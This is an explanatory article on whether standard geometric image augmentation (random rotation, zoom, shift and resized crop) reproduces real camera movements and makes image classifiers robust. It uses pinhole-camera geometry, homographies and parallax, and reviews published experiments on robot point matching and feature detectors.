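# Does standard image augmentation match real-world variation and make image classifiers robust?

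## What do random rotation, zoom and shift do, and what would count as robustness?

Image classification assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using labelled photographs. Because labelled photographs are expensive, engineers also train on altered copies. They rotate each photograph a little, enlarge part of it or slide it sideways, and keep the original label. This is called data augmentation. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) traces related ideas back to at least 1992, and AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, relied on it.

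A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers with $H$ rows, $W$ columns and three values (red, green and blue) at each point. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting the picture one pixel to the left changes many of them, but a person wouldn't notice the difference. A classifier $f$ uses the grid to compute a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score.

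Training needs a number for how wrong the network is. That number is the loss, $L(\theta; x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $x$ for a photograph and $y$ for its correct label. The loss is large when the correct category gets a low score. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss over all $n$ photographs small:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

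### Moving the pixels

Give each pixel a position $(u, v)$, counted from the centre of the image. Rotating by an angle $\varphi$, zooming by a factor $s$ and shifting by $(a, b)$ pixels sends it to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = s\begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

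*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula for rotation and shift, without the zoom factor $s$. For example, if a pixel is 100 places from the centre along the first axis, a rotation of 10° moves it to about $(98.5, 17.4)$. A zoom of 1.2 then moves it to about $(118.2, 20.8)$, and finally a shift of $(5, -3)$ moves it to about $(123.2, 17.8)$.

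The position 123.2 falls between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which softens the picture slightly. Rotation also leaves empty wedges in the corners. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black in their main experiments; reflecting the image at its border is another option. The same four numbers determine how every point in the picture moves, whether it belongs to a lamp post in the foreground or a hill behind it, because the transformation doesn't take distance from the camera into account.

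In PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, the random version draws the angle, the shift and the zoom factor uniformly from ranges that the engineer sets. Write $t$ for one such transformation and $Q$ for the distribution it comes from. Training with augmentation then minimises

$$\bar{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\big[L(\theta; t(x_i), y_i)\big]$$

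so the loss on each photograph gives way to its average over random alterations. Nobody computes that average in full. At every training step the software picks a small batch of photographs, draws a fresh $t$ for each and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered copies. Chen and colleagues point out that the expected direction of such a step is exactly the direction that lowers $\bar{R}$. The label $y_i$ never changes in the formula, whatever $t$ does to the picture, and $Q$ is somebody's guess about which alterations matter and how often.

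### Random resized crop, step by step

The most common way to zoom and shift does not use the formula directly. Random resized crop cuts out a rectangle and stretches it to the network's input size. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._geometry* sets out the procedure:

1. Draw the crop's area uniformly between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area.
2. Draw its aspect ratio (width over height) between 3/4 and 4/3, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so that wide and tall crops are equally likely.
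3. Compute the width as $\sqrt{\text{area} \times \text{ratio}}$ and the height as $\sqrt{\text{area} / \text{ratio}}$, both rounded to whole pixels.
4. If the rectangle fits inside the photograph, place it at a random position. If it doesn't, draw again, up to ten times in all, and after that fall back on a central crop.
5. Resize the result to the input size, often 224 by 224 pixels.

A photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high has 187,500 pixels. If the draw gives an area fraction of 0.25 and an aspect ratio of 1, the crop should cover 46,875 pixels, so the code rounds the square root of that to get a side of 217 pixels. A square that size fits in 284 horizontal and 159 vertical positions, and the code picks one. An object 100 pixels on a side fills 5.3% of the original photograph. If the crop contains all of the object, it fills 21.2% of the crop, about four times as much. The crop may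 also miss the object altogether, but the label stays the same.

A crop that isn't square comes out stretched, because step 5 forces it into a square. On this photograph, a square crop of more than 75% of the area would be taller than the picture. The code discards such draws, so large crops turn up somewhat less often than the uniform draw in step 1 suggests.

Random cropping, the best-known zoom augmentation, systematically makes objects larger in training than at test time, even with the same camera. The standard test procedure skips the random crop. It scales the photograph so that its shorter side is about 1.15 times the input size, then cuts out the centre. The 100-pixel object ends up about 69 pixels wide under that procedure, against 103 in the training crop above. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated that, on average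 over all draws, an object appears at about 0.80 times its training size when the network is tested. In the extreme case, it appears at about a third of its training size.

### Two reasons to augment, and why one can't vouch for the other

A network with millions of adjustable numbers can fit incidental details of its training photographs, such as one cat's exact position on one sofa. This is called overfitting, and augmentation is a good way to reduce it. Chen and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, with no augmentation, with random mirroring, and with mirroring plus random crops. Over 15 repetitions, augmentation raised accuracy on unseen images, and it helped most when they halved the training set.

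Their theory explains the gain by assuming that a transformed photograph is as likely to occur as the original. If that holds exactly, averaging over transformations makes the trained model depend less on which photographs happened to be in the sample, without adding bias. If it holds only approximately, averaging also adds a bias that grows with the distance between the distributions of original and transformed photographs, and augmentation may not help at all. In either case, any improvement is in performance on new photographs from the same source.

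The other reason to augment is to prepare the network for conditions that its training set lacks, such as a phone held at an odd angle or a camera mounted on a ceiling. Test accuracy can't show whether this has worked. Modas (2022) notes in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that researchers usually measure it on held-out photographs that they assume come from the same distribution as the training set. Suppose one test photograph in a hundred shows its object from steeply above. A network that gets every one of those wrong can still score as high as 99%. If augmentation improves its accuracy only on the other ninety-nine, its overall score rises even though it still fails on photographs taken from steeply above.

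Augmentation can also help without resembling anything real. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) compared augmented copies with extra real photographs. On test data unlike the training set, varied copies that did not fit the original distribution could be worth more than additional real data. The paper also found that augmentation adds randomness to training, which steers the network towards solutions where small changes to $\theta$ do little harm. These findings count against the view that only realistic copies are useful, and they mean that a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the copies were realistic. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) describes augmentation as only indirectly related to robustness, since it prevents overfitting but can't serve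 as a measure of robustness.

Training a network on a transformation may not make it robust even to larger versions of that same transformation. Modas gives the example of a network trained on rotations of up to 10°, which may not be robust to larger rotations.

### Three measures

A definition of robustness must specify which image changes it covers. Let $T$ be a set of allowed transformations, such as all rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to 10% of the image's width and height.

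**Invariance** is the strictest property. The output must stay the same under every member of the set:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

Mathematicians prefer $T$ to be a group, which means, among other things, that doing two allowed transformations in a row gives another allowed one. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) drops that requirement for practical use. Rotations of up to 30°, for example, don't meet it, because two 20° turns in the same direction make a 40° turn.

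**Consistency** relaxes "every" to "how often". It is the probability that the output survives a random draw, averaged over $n$ test images:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{t \sim Q}\big[f(t(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Scher and Trügler estimate it simply, by drawing many random changes, running the classifier on each and counting how often the answer differs from the one for the original image. For shifts, Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, compares two random shifts of the same image with each other, so the numbers from the two methods aren't interchangeable. If an image keeps its original label in 90% of draws, two independent draws agree with each other only 81% to 82% of the time.

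How the image is shifted also matters. For CIFAR-10, Zhang used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, Zhang used shifted crops of a larger picture. Only the shifted crops resemble what a camera does, and *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) builds its tests around that difference. Real crops bring in new content at the border, so even a network designed for shifts is not guaranteed to be perfectly consistent. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) acknowledges this for tests with shifts of up to 32 pixels.

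Neither property requires the answer to be right. A classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture is perfectly invariant and perfectly consistent.

**Worst-case accuracy** brings the correct label back in. It is the share of images that the classifier gets right under all allowed transformations:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

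The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so a single failure anywhere in $T$ gives the image a score of 0. Engstrom and colleagues approximated the minimum by trying a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775 combinations per image. A network that is right on 770 of them has an average accuracy of 99.4% on that image and a worst-case accuracy of zero. The grid can miss failures that lie between its points, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than measured. An ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76% on unaltered images to 31% under this search.

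### Who chooses the change

The appropriate measure depends on where the change comes from. Natural variation comes from the camera, its position, the light and the scene. A photographer may choose the angle, but not with the classifier in mind. Post-processing happens after capture, when a website compresses the file, an app applies a filter or a program resizes the picture, and its purpose is to save storage or change how the picture looks. An adversarial perturbation differs from both because an attacker chooses it for the error it causes. In the standard setting that Modas describes, the attacker searches for the small change to the pixel values that raises the loss most, within a set size limit.

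The same alteration can be natural or adversarial, depending on how it arose. A 12° tilt is natural variation if someone held the phone carelessly, and adversarial if someone tried 775 combinations and kept the one that fooled the classifier. Average accuracy and consistency are suitable measures of robustness to natural variation, provided $Q$ resembles what photographers actually do, but robustness to an attacker should be measured only by the worst case.

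Scher and Trügler show that robustness to attacks and robustness to accidental changes can't be used as measures of each other. A very small change may be enough to make a classifier get one image wrong, but only a specific change that rarely happens by chance. Another image may require a larger change, but many different changes would work. An attacker can break the first more easily, yet accidental changes may be just as likely to cause an error on either image.

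### The claim under test

*What Is Image Augmentation?*, the guide to the Albumentations software library for altering training images, fairly states the case for geometric augmentation. Collecting photographs under the same conditions forever would eventually produce variations that a finite dataset lacks. Small transformations fill those gaps, which the guide calls densification. In its example, a dermatologist holds an instrument flat on the skin, but in practice it tilts and turns a little and isn't always centred on the lesion. Small rotations, shifts and crops supply the versions missing from the sample.

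In that form, the claim is modest and quite plausible. It concerns new images collected in the same way, which is also the case that Chen and colleagues' theory covers. The authors sensibly say that a human annotator must still give the altered picture the same label, and that the rotation range should start from measured tilt, so a camera that rolls by up to 7° calls for rotations of about that size. Their starter recipe keeps at least 80% of the image area when cropping, whereas PyTorch's default minimum is 8%. They distinguish densification from deliberately unrealistic "stress" augmentation, which they recommend for forcing a network to rely on more than one feature. They also say that "there is no substitute for representative training data".

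But the guide also recommends geometric transforms for "different framing and viewpoint conventions" when the conditions of use differ from those of collection, and it lists rotation, affine and perspective transforms as the answer to viewpoint failures. This is a much bigger claim. Cropping the same picture differently can change its framing, but a change of viewpoint means that the camera has moved, and whether transforming a flat image can reproduce that depends on geometry.

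## Which camera movements can a flat image transformation reproduce?

Transforming a flat image can imitate turning the camera on the spot or zooming the lens, in some cases exactly. It generally can't imitate moving the camera to a new position, because the new image would depend on how far away each object was, and an ordinary photograph doesn't record distance.

### The pinhole camera

The simplest useful model of a camera replaces the lens with a single point, the optical centre, and assumes that all light enters through it. Measure positions from that point, with $X$ running to the right, $Y$ downwards and $Z$ straight ahead along the optical axis, the line in which the camera points. Something at $(X, Y, Z)$ appears in the picture at

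$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are pixel positions counted from the centre, as before, and $f$ is the focal length, expressed in pixels. *Manual panorama stitching from multiple views*, a textbook chapter on joining overlapping photographs, describes projection simply as division by depth.

The examples in this section use a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so a picture 1,000 pixels wide covers an angle of about 53°. Seen side-on, a 20 cm toy car 1 m away and a 4 m real car 20 m away are both 200 pixels long in the picture. Everything on a line through the optical centre lands on the same pixel, and the pixel's value alone can't be used to work out how far along the line the light started.

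### Turning and zooming

That loss of depth does no harm if the camera only turns. Write a pixel as the column $\mathbf{x} = (u, v, 1)^\top$ and collect the focal length in a matrix:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} f & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & f & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The thing visible at that pixel sits somewhere along the direction $K^{-1}\mathbf{x}$, at the point $Z K^{-1}\mathbf{x}$ for some unknown depth $Z$. Now turn the camera about its optical centre. The scene stays put, but its coordinates relative to the camera change, and a rotation matrix $R$ gives the new ones, $Z R K^{-1}\mathbf{x}$. To find the new pixel, multiply by $K$ and divide by the third coordinate. Since $Z$ multiplies all three coordinates, the division cancels it:

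$$\mathbf{x}' \simeq K R K^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}$$

The sign $\simeq$ means that the two sides agree after division by the third coordinate. The formula no longer contains depth, so one 3-by-3 matrix moves every pixel to the right place, whatever the scene contains. Such a mapping, called a homography, keeps straight lines straight but can make parallel lines converge. It has eight adjustable numbers because only the ratios between the matrix's nine entries matter.

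*Projectivities*, a set of lecture notes, repeats the derivation with a different focal length for the second picture. The matrix becomes $K' R K^{-1}$, which covers a camera that turns and zooms at once. Collins, in slides for a computer vision course, pictures each photograph from the turning camera as a small window onto a complete, fixed panorama taken from where the camera stands. There can therefore be no parallax, meaning that near objects never slide across distant ones.

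How well do the standard augmentations match this family of movements? Rolling the camera about its optical axis, as when someone holds a phone crookedly, is the easiest case. The matrix $R$ then mixes only the first two coordinates, which $K$ scales by the same factor, so $K$ and $K^{-1}$ cancel and leave

$$K R K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi & 0 \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

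Rolling the camera about its optical axis has the same effect as the image rotation used in augmentation. The match is exact at any angle and for any scene, as long as the optical axis passes through the centre of the picture. If the photograph has been cropped off-centre, the image rotates about a different point, so reproducing the roll takes a rotation plus a shift.

A flat image transformation can also reproduce zooming exactly. If the camera doesn't turn, the matrix is $K'K^{-1}$, which only multiplies $u$ and $v$ by $f'/f$. Changing the focal length from 1,000 to 1,200 pixels enlarges the picture about its centre by a factor of 1.2.

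Panning (turning left or right) and tilting (turning up or down) are where the shift comes in, and here the match is only approximate. A pan by an angle $\theta$ sends a pixel to

$$u' = f\,\frac{u + f\tan\theta}{f - u\tan\theta}, \qquad v' = \frac{f\,v}{\cos\theta\,(f - u\tan\theta)}$$

A 1° pan moves the centre of the picture by $1{,}000 \times \tan 1° \approx 17.5$ pixels. A point 500 pixels off centre, at the edge that the picture's contents move towards, shifts by about 22. Points away from the horizontal midline also move vertically, which doesn't happen in a sideways shift. The corner at $(500, 375)$ moves about 3.4 pixels further from the midline and the corner at $(-500, 375)$ moves about 3.2 pixels towards it, so a rectangle becomes a slight trapezium.

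This hardly matters for small turns, because shrinking a 1,000-pixel picture to 224 pixels reduces the 4.5-pixel discrepancy to about one pixel. At 10° the discrepancy is no longer negligible, since the centre moves 176 pixels and the edge point 242. Software libraries offer a perspective augmentation that pulls the four corners of a picture by random amounts, and it can produce the right trapezium. But it varies all eight degrees of freedom, whereas turning and zooming a given camera changes only four numbers (three angles and a focal length). Most random corner-pulls therefore don't match any turn of a real camera.

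For a flat transformation to reproduce a camera's rotation exactly, the camera must turn about its optical centre. Bourke (2015), in *Fundamental parallax error when blending images from multiple cameras*, explains that panorama photographers take care to do this because turning a camera about any other axis displaces near and far objects differently. Someone who holds a phone 40 cm in front of them and turns their whole body by 10° also moves the phone about 7 cm. This movement shifts an object at 2 m by roughly 28 pixels relative to a wall at 10 m. If the view contains only distant mountains, it causes practically no relative shift.

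### Changing position

If the camera moves sideways by a distance $a$ without turning, every $X$ falls by $a$, so a pixel moves from $u$ to $u - fa/Z$. If it instead moves forward by $d$, every $Z$ falls by $d$, and a pixel moves from $u$ to $u \times Z/(Z-d)$. Both new positions depend on the depth $Z$. The table applies the formulas to an object 2 m away with a background 10 m away.

| What the photographer does | Effect on the object at 2 m | Effect on the background at 10 m |
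|---|---|---|
| Pans by 1° | moves 17.5 pixels at the centre | moves 17.5 pixels at the centre |
| Moves 10 cm sideways | moves 50 pixels | moves 10 pixels |
| Doubles the focal length | 2 times larger | 2 times larger |
| Moves 1 m forward | 2 times larger | 1.11 times larger |

If an object is 2 m from the camera and the background is 10 m away, moving the camera sideways might shift the object by 50 pixels and the background by 10. Shifting the image can't reproduce this because it moves both by the same amount. Zooming in by a factor of two makes the object as large as it would look from 1 m away, but makes the background nearly twice as large as it would look from there. A photo of a dog taken from close up therefore shows a wider stretch of garden behind it than a photo taken from further away and enlarged until the dog is the same size.

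The object's shape in the image changes as well. If the front of an object is 1.8 m from the camera and the back is 2.2 m away, a 1 m step forward makes the front appear 2.25 times larger but the back only 1.83 times larger. This is why noses look big in photographs taken at arm's length, and cropping a portrait taken from across the room cannot reproduce that effect.

A flat transformation also can't show surfaces that the first photograph never recorded. In the sideways example, the object moves 40 pixels relative to the background, so it uncovers a strip of background up to 40 pixels wide on one side and hides a similar strip on the other. Moving the camera further around the object brings its far side into view. A transformation can only rearrange and blend the pixels it has, so it can't show a handle that was hidden behind a mug. A more elaborate formula might move the pixels by the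 right distances, but it couldn't supply the missing surfaces. *Learning Dense Feature Matching via Lifting Single 2D Image to 3D Space* (2025) partly addresses these problems by estimating a depth for each pixel of a single photograph, building a 3D surface from the depths and rendering it from new positions.

### When the scene is flat or far away

There is an important exception. If everything in view lies on one plane, a homography still relates the two pictures exactly, even if the camera has moved. To see why, describe the plane by its distance $D$ from the first camera and the unit vector $\mathbf{n}$ at right angles to it, so that every point $\mathbf{p}$ on the plane satisfies $\mathbf{n}^\top\mathbf{p} = D$. A camera movement turns $\mathbf{p}$ into $R\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{t}$ accounts for the change of position. Since $\mathbf{n}^\top\mathbf{p}/D$ equals 1, multiplying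 $\mathbf{t}$ by it changes nothing:

$$R\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{t}\,\frac{\mathbf{n}^\top\mathbf{p}}{D} = \left(R + \frac{\mathbf{t}\,\mathbf{n}^\top}{D}\right)\mathbf{p}$$

The right-hand side is again a fixed matrix times $\mathbf{p}$, so the unknown depth cancels as it did for a turning camera. Phone apps rely on this when they straighten a photograph of a page. For the same reason, flat warps are a good source of training data for flat objects. *Homographic Navigation* (2026) describes a system that guides a user's camera into a chosen position in front of a flat object. The system's first model is trained to find the object using a single reference image and randomly generated homographies of it.

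Distant scenes behave much like flat ones. *SuperPoint* (2017), which introduced a widely used detector of distinctive image points, lists turning cameras, distant scenes and planar scenes as the cases where homographies are exact or almost exact. It also argues that homographies are a good model of viewpoint change in general, because "most of the world is reasonably planar". That is a fair description of streets, floors and façades, which matter a lot for robot navigation, but much less so of the photographs that image classifiers learn from, which tend to show one object at close range.

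For a sideways move, the relative displacement between a near depth $Z_1$ and a far depth $Z_2$ is $fa(1/Z_1 - 1/Z_2)$. If the camera moves 10 cm, this is a twentieth of a pixel for hills between 1 and 2 km away. For a mug whose near side is 45 cm away and whose far side is 55 cm away, it is 40 pixels, as much as between the object and the background in the earlier example. The difficulty depends on the depth of the scene relative to its distance, so a single mug on a desk can be harder for a flat transformation than a whole landscape.

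### What else is different about a second photograph

Even where the geometry matches perfectly, a transformed copy differs from the picture the camera would have taken, most noticeably at the edges. When a camera turns slightly, as Shifman and Weiss point out, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new part enters on the other, and networks can react even to a one-pixel shift of this kind. A shifted copy has only filler where the new part would be. Rotation leaves large gaps. Turning a square picture by 10° about its centre leaves 7% of the frame without data, and turning it by 30° leaves 15%, whereas a real photograph taken at a 30° roll has scenery right into its corners. Random cropping avoids this problem because the new material at the border comes from the rest of the original photograph, but the crop always shows less of the scene than the full photograph.

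A longer lens records texture that the original photograph missed, whereas software enlarging that photograph has to interpolate. How much this matters depends on the crop. The 217-pixel crop worked out earlier is so close to 224 pixels that little detail is missing when it is resized. PyTorch's smallest default crop of the same photograph is only about 122 pixels on a side, so resizing it to 224 spreads about 15,000 measured pixels over 50,000 positions. The enlarged object is blurrier than it would be if the photographer had walked closer.

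A camera that moves while taking a picture can also blur and distort it. A pan at 30° per second shifts the picture by about 10 pixels in 20 milliseconds, so an exposure of that length smears fine detail over about 10 pixels. Many phone sensors have a rolling shutter, which means they read the picture row by row. If reading takes 20 milliseconds, the bottom row is shifted about 10 pixels relative to the top row, which makes a door frame lean. A flat transformation called a shear can imitate this lean, but random rotation, zoom and shift don't include one.

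Focus depends on depth, so it raises the same difficulty as parallax. When a lens refocuses from 2 m to 1 m to keep an object sharp, the background grows blurrier. Enlarging the old photograph only enlarges the blur already in it. Automatic exposure also darkens the whole picture when a bright window comes into view. According to the panorama chapter, exposure and the darkening towards a picture's corners differ between overlapping shots even when the camera only turns, so stitching software has to blend the seams. Highlights on shiny surfaces shift too as the camera moves.

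Augmentations such as random blur and random brightness imitate some of these effects, but they usually apply the same change to the whole image and sample the blur independently of the movement that would have caused it.

### What happened when a robot's camera moved

The geometry shows which camera movements a flat transformation gets wrong, but not how much those errors hurt a trained network's performance. Graf, Adrian and colleagues (2022) tested this one camera movement at a time in *Learning Dense Visual Descriptors using Image Augmentations for Robot Manipulation Tasks*. Their task was matching points between pictures for a robot, not classification. To pick up a package by its paper label, the robot must find the same spot on the package in every new picture. Their network assigns each pixel a descriptor, here a list of 64 numbers, which should be nearly the same for one physical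 spot in every view.

They trained the network in two ways and compared the results. The usual method uses pairs of real photographs of a scene taken from different positions, with depth measurements to match pixels that show the same spot. The other method needs only one photograph. It makes two randomly altered copies and tracks where each pixel went. The alterations were rotation through any angle, shrinking to as little as half size, perspective distortion, cropping with resizing, and colour changes. The networks trained on real pairs also got these alterations, each with a probability of 50%, so the two methods differed in whether the matching pixels came from a real change of viewpoint.

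A camera on a robot's wrist filmed eight arrangements of objects on a table. Each arrangement served once as the test scene. For each test, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of pictures, with 200 points in each pair, and measured the distance in pixels between the network's match and the true match.

With flat alterations, the median error was 5.1 pixels, only 1.9 more than with real pairs. But nearly twice as many matches were more than 50 pixels off (10.1% against 5.4%), and the mean error was 21.5 pixels against 13.5. For a robot, a match 50 pixels away may be on the wrong object, so these large errors probably matter more than the median.

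The researchers then filmed the scene with three camera movements, each in isolation, and compared a fixed starting picture with pictures taken progressively further along. In the first, the camera looked straight down at the table and rolled about its optical axis. In the second, it moved towards and away from the table. In the third, it moved over the scene on a half-sphere, always facing the middle from the same distance. They plotted the 75th percentile of the error across points.

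Training on flat transformations held up well over a large range of roll and approach. For the half-sphere, it did clearly worse once the viewing angle had changed by more than 45°, and training on real pairs did better. Graf and colleagues explain that hidden parts of the objects come into view and others disappear, which flat transformations don't reproduce.

The success with roll was expected, since image rotation reproduces it exactly. Approach probably did well because the scene was nearly flat, which would explain the difference from the table above, where moving forward and zooming gave very different results. If a camera 60 cm above a tabletop moves down to 40 cm, the tabletop grows by a factor of 1.5 in the image and the top of a box 5 cm high grows by 1.57, so zoom imitates approach well. It would imitate approach poorly for a dog in a garden, so this result shouldn't be applied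 to such pictures.

Graf and colleagues also retrained the network with every combination of alterations. With all of them, the mean error was 17.2 pixels. Leaving out rotation and shrinking raised it to 97.1. Rotation, shrinking and cropping alone, which is close to standard geometric augmentation, gave 23.1. Adding perspective distortion to those three lowered the mean to 19.4 but raised the median slightly, from 4.5 to 5.1, so it reduced large errors but made other predictions slightly less precise.

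Two features of the experiment make the flat transformations look more effective than they otherwise would. The training photographs came from a camera moving around the scenes, so they showed the objects from many sides, although the network was never trained on matched pairs of views. The test photographs also showed the same objects as the training photographs. When the researchers trained the network on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and repeated the tests of the three camera movements, it handled small changes but failed on large ones.

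The advantage of real pairs disappeared on five objects that neither network had seen before. The median error was 6.4 pixels with real pairs and 6.0 with flat alterations, and the mean error was 43 pixels for both. Learning how particular boxes and gloves look from the side apparently didn't teach the network much about how other objects look from the side.

### Harder tests of the same idea

In *Cycle-Correspondence Loss*, Adrian, Kupcsik and colleagues (2024), including members of the same group, ran a harder test. They marked points by hand on 12 objects in 80 photographs, each showing a different arrangement, often with new backgrounds and large changes of pose. A model trained on flat transformations placed 23.6% of points within 10 pixels of the correct position, compared with 47.6% for one trained on real image pairs.

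They also tried a third method, which needs no depth measurements. It picks a point in one photograph, finds the best match in another photograph of the rearranged objects, and then searches for the starting point again in an altered copy of the first. If the search ends in the wrong place, one of the matches was wrong, and training corrects for it. A fixed camera recorded the photographs in five minutes while someone shuffled the objects by hand. Turning an object in front of a camera exposes its other sides, just as walking around it would. This method scored 43.8%.

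In their grasping experiment, however, a robot succeeded in 41.4% of attempts with the network trained on flat alterations and 44.8% with the one trained on real pairs, which is no real difference over a few dozen attempts. Training on the shuffled photographs raised success to 70.7%. They explain that both weaker methods pair pictures of the same scene, so the network learns to rely on the background and fails when the background changes. Part of what looks like a failure to handle viewpoint may therefore be a failure to handle new surroundings, which training on real changes of viewpoint doesn't fix by itself.

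Youssef and Vasconcelos (2024), in *NeRF-Supervised Feature Point Detection and Description*, ran a comparison that separates flat scenes from deep ones. SuperPoint and the newer SiLK, two detectors of distinctive points, normally learn from photographs warped by random homographies. Youssef and Vasconcelos retrained both on views of ten scenes rendered by neural radiance fields, which are networks that learn a scene from photographs and can then draw it from new positions.

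On a benchmark where homographies relate all the pictures, SiLK recovered the correct mapping to within 3 pixels in 84% of cases with its original training and 75% after training on rendered views. Rendered views helped on indoor photographs with real depth, where the task is to work out how the camera moved. They raised SiLK's score from 27.8 to 32.3 out of 100, allowing errors of up to 20°. This pattern fits the geometry only imperfectly. SuperPoint gained only 0.3 points on the indoor test, and SiLK did slightly worse at the same tolerance on one of the two outdoor collections. Much of the deficit after training on rendered views in the flat benchmark came from changes in lighting.

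When Youssef and Vasconcelos left rotation and scaling out of SiLK's new training on rendered views, the detector could no longer match points in rotated or rescaled pictures. Putting these flat transformations back restored the ability. The virtual cameras had followed smooth paths around each scene with only small turns, so the views presumably included little camera roll, which a flat rotation reproduces exactly without any rendering.

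## How closely do the usual settings match the variation in real photographs?

A transformation can reproduce a real camera movement exactly and still appear far more often in training than in real photographs. Rotation is the clearest example. Rotating an image matches rolling the camera at any angle, but if an engineer draws rotations uniformly from up to 30° in either direction, only one in six is within 5° of level, and half exceed 15°.

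How unrealistic that is depends on how level people hold their cameras. ImageNet's labels don't record the camera's sideways tilt, so someone would have to estimate it from horizons or upright edges. Suppose, for illustration, that the tilt follows a bell curve centered on level, with a standard deviation of 3°. About 90% of photographs would then lie within 5° of level, and fewer than one in a million would tilt by more than 15°. Real photographs surely include more large tilts than that, because some people tilt the camera on purpose, but deliberate tilts would have to be very common for half of all photographs to lean by more than 15°.

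The random rotation also adds to any tilt the photograph already has. Rotations drawn uniformly from up to 30° in either direction have a standard deviation of 17.3°, so in this example the tilt of the altered copies would have a standard deviation of about 17.6°. Nearly all the variation in tilt that the network trains on would come from the software setting rather than the photographers.

Chen and colleagues assume in their theory that a transformed photograph is as likely to occur as the original. For that to hold, a picture tilted by 25° would have to be about as common as a level one, not just something a camera could have taken.

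### Where photographers put things

Position and size are easier to measure than roll. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers. The eyes show where the face is, and the distance between them shows how large it appears. Almost all the pictures were close-ups with the face in the centre. Azulay and Weiss also ran a chi-squared test, which checks whether counts depart from an expected pattern, for all ImageNet categories. They describe the dataset as extremely biased in the positions and sizes of its objects. This is photographer's bias, the tendency of people to photograph things centred, upright and at a familiar size. It also affects how networks react to one-pixel shifts.

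Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, measured the same thing automatically. They used a network that separates the main object from its background to draw a box around the object in every ImageNet training photograph. The centre of the box was 50% of the way across the picture, plus or minus 5%, and its area ranged from 31% to 74% of the image. They call the 5% a standard error, but a standard error for more than a million photographs would be far smaller, so the figure probably describes some kind of spread, perhaps between categories.

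Part of this centring is unavoidable. A square box that covers half of a square picture has sides 71% as long as the picture's, so its centre can be at most about 15% of the picture's width from the middle, horizontally or vertically, if the whole box is to fit in the frame. Still, the measurements suggest that objects in these photographs vary much more in size than in position.

Random resized crop changes both of them a lot. It chooses the crop's area uniformly between 8% and 100% of the photograph, so at least 46% of crops are too small to contain a box that covers half the picture. At least a quarter of crops must cut off part of an object at the small end of the measured range, and at least 70% must do so for an object at the large end. People do photograph things that are partly out of frame, but presumably less often than that.

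A camera on a ceiling or a robot has no photographer to centre the subject, so wide ranges of position and size may well match its pictures better than they match ImageNet's. The same setting can therefore be wrong for one use and about right for another.

### Why objects look bigger in training

Random crops also create a mismatch in object size between training and testing that is unrelated to how people take photographs. Touvron and colleagues compared the magnification at each stage and calculated that objects appear, on average, 0.80 times as large in testing as in training.

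Take a square photograph $M$ pixels wide, and suppose that the training crop is a square covering a share $\sigma^2$ of its area. The crop is $\sigma M$ pixels wide. Stretching it to the network's input width $K$ magnifies everything by $K/(\sigma M)$. At test time, the software instead resizes the whole photograph to a width $K'$ and then cuts out the centre, which magnifies everything by $K'/M$. Dividing one by the other gives

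$$\frac{\text{size in testing}}{\text{size in training}} = \sigma\,\frac{K'}{K}$$

The photograph's own resolution has cancelled. The usual value of $K'/K$ is about 1.15. Since the code draws the area $\sigma^2$ uniformly between 0.08 and 1, the average of $\sigma$ is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1 - 0.08^{3/2}}{1 - 0.08} \approx 0.71$$

and 0.71 times 1.15 is about 0.8. The object looks larger in training whenever the crop covers less than about 76% of the photograph, which happens in nearly three draws out of four. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) expresses the mismatch in areas. The central crop used in testing covers about 77% of a square photograph, compared with an average of 54% for the training crops.

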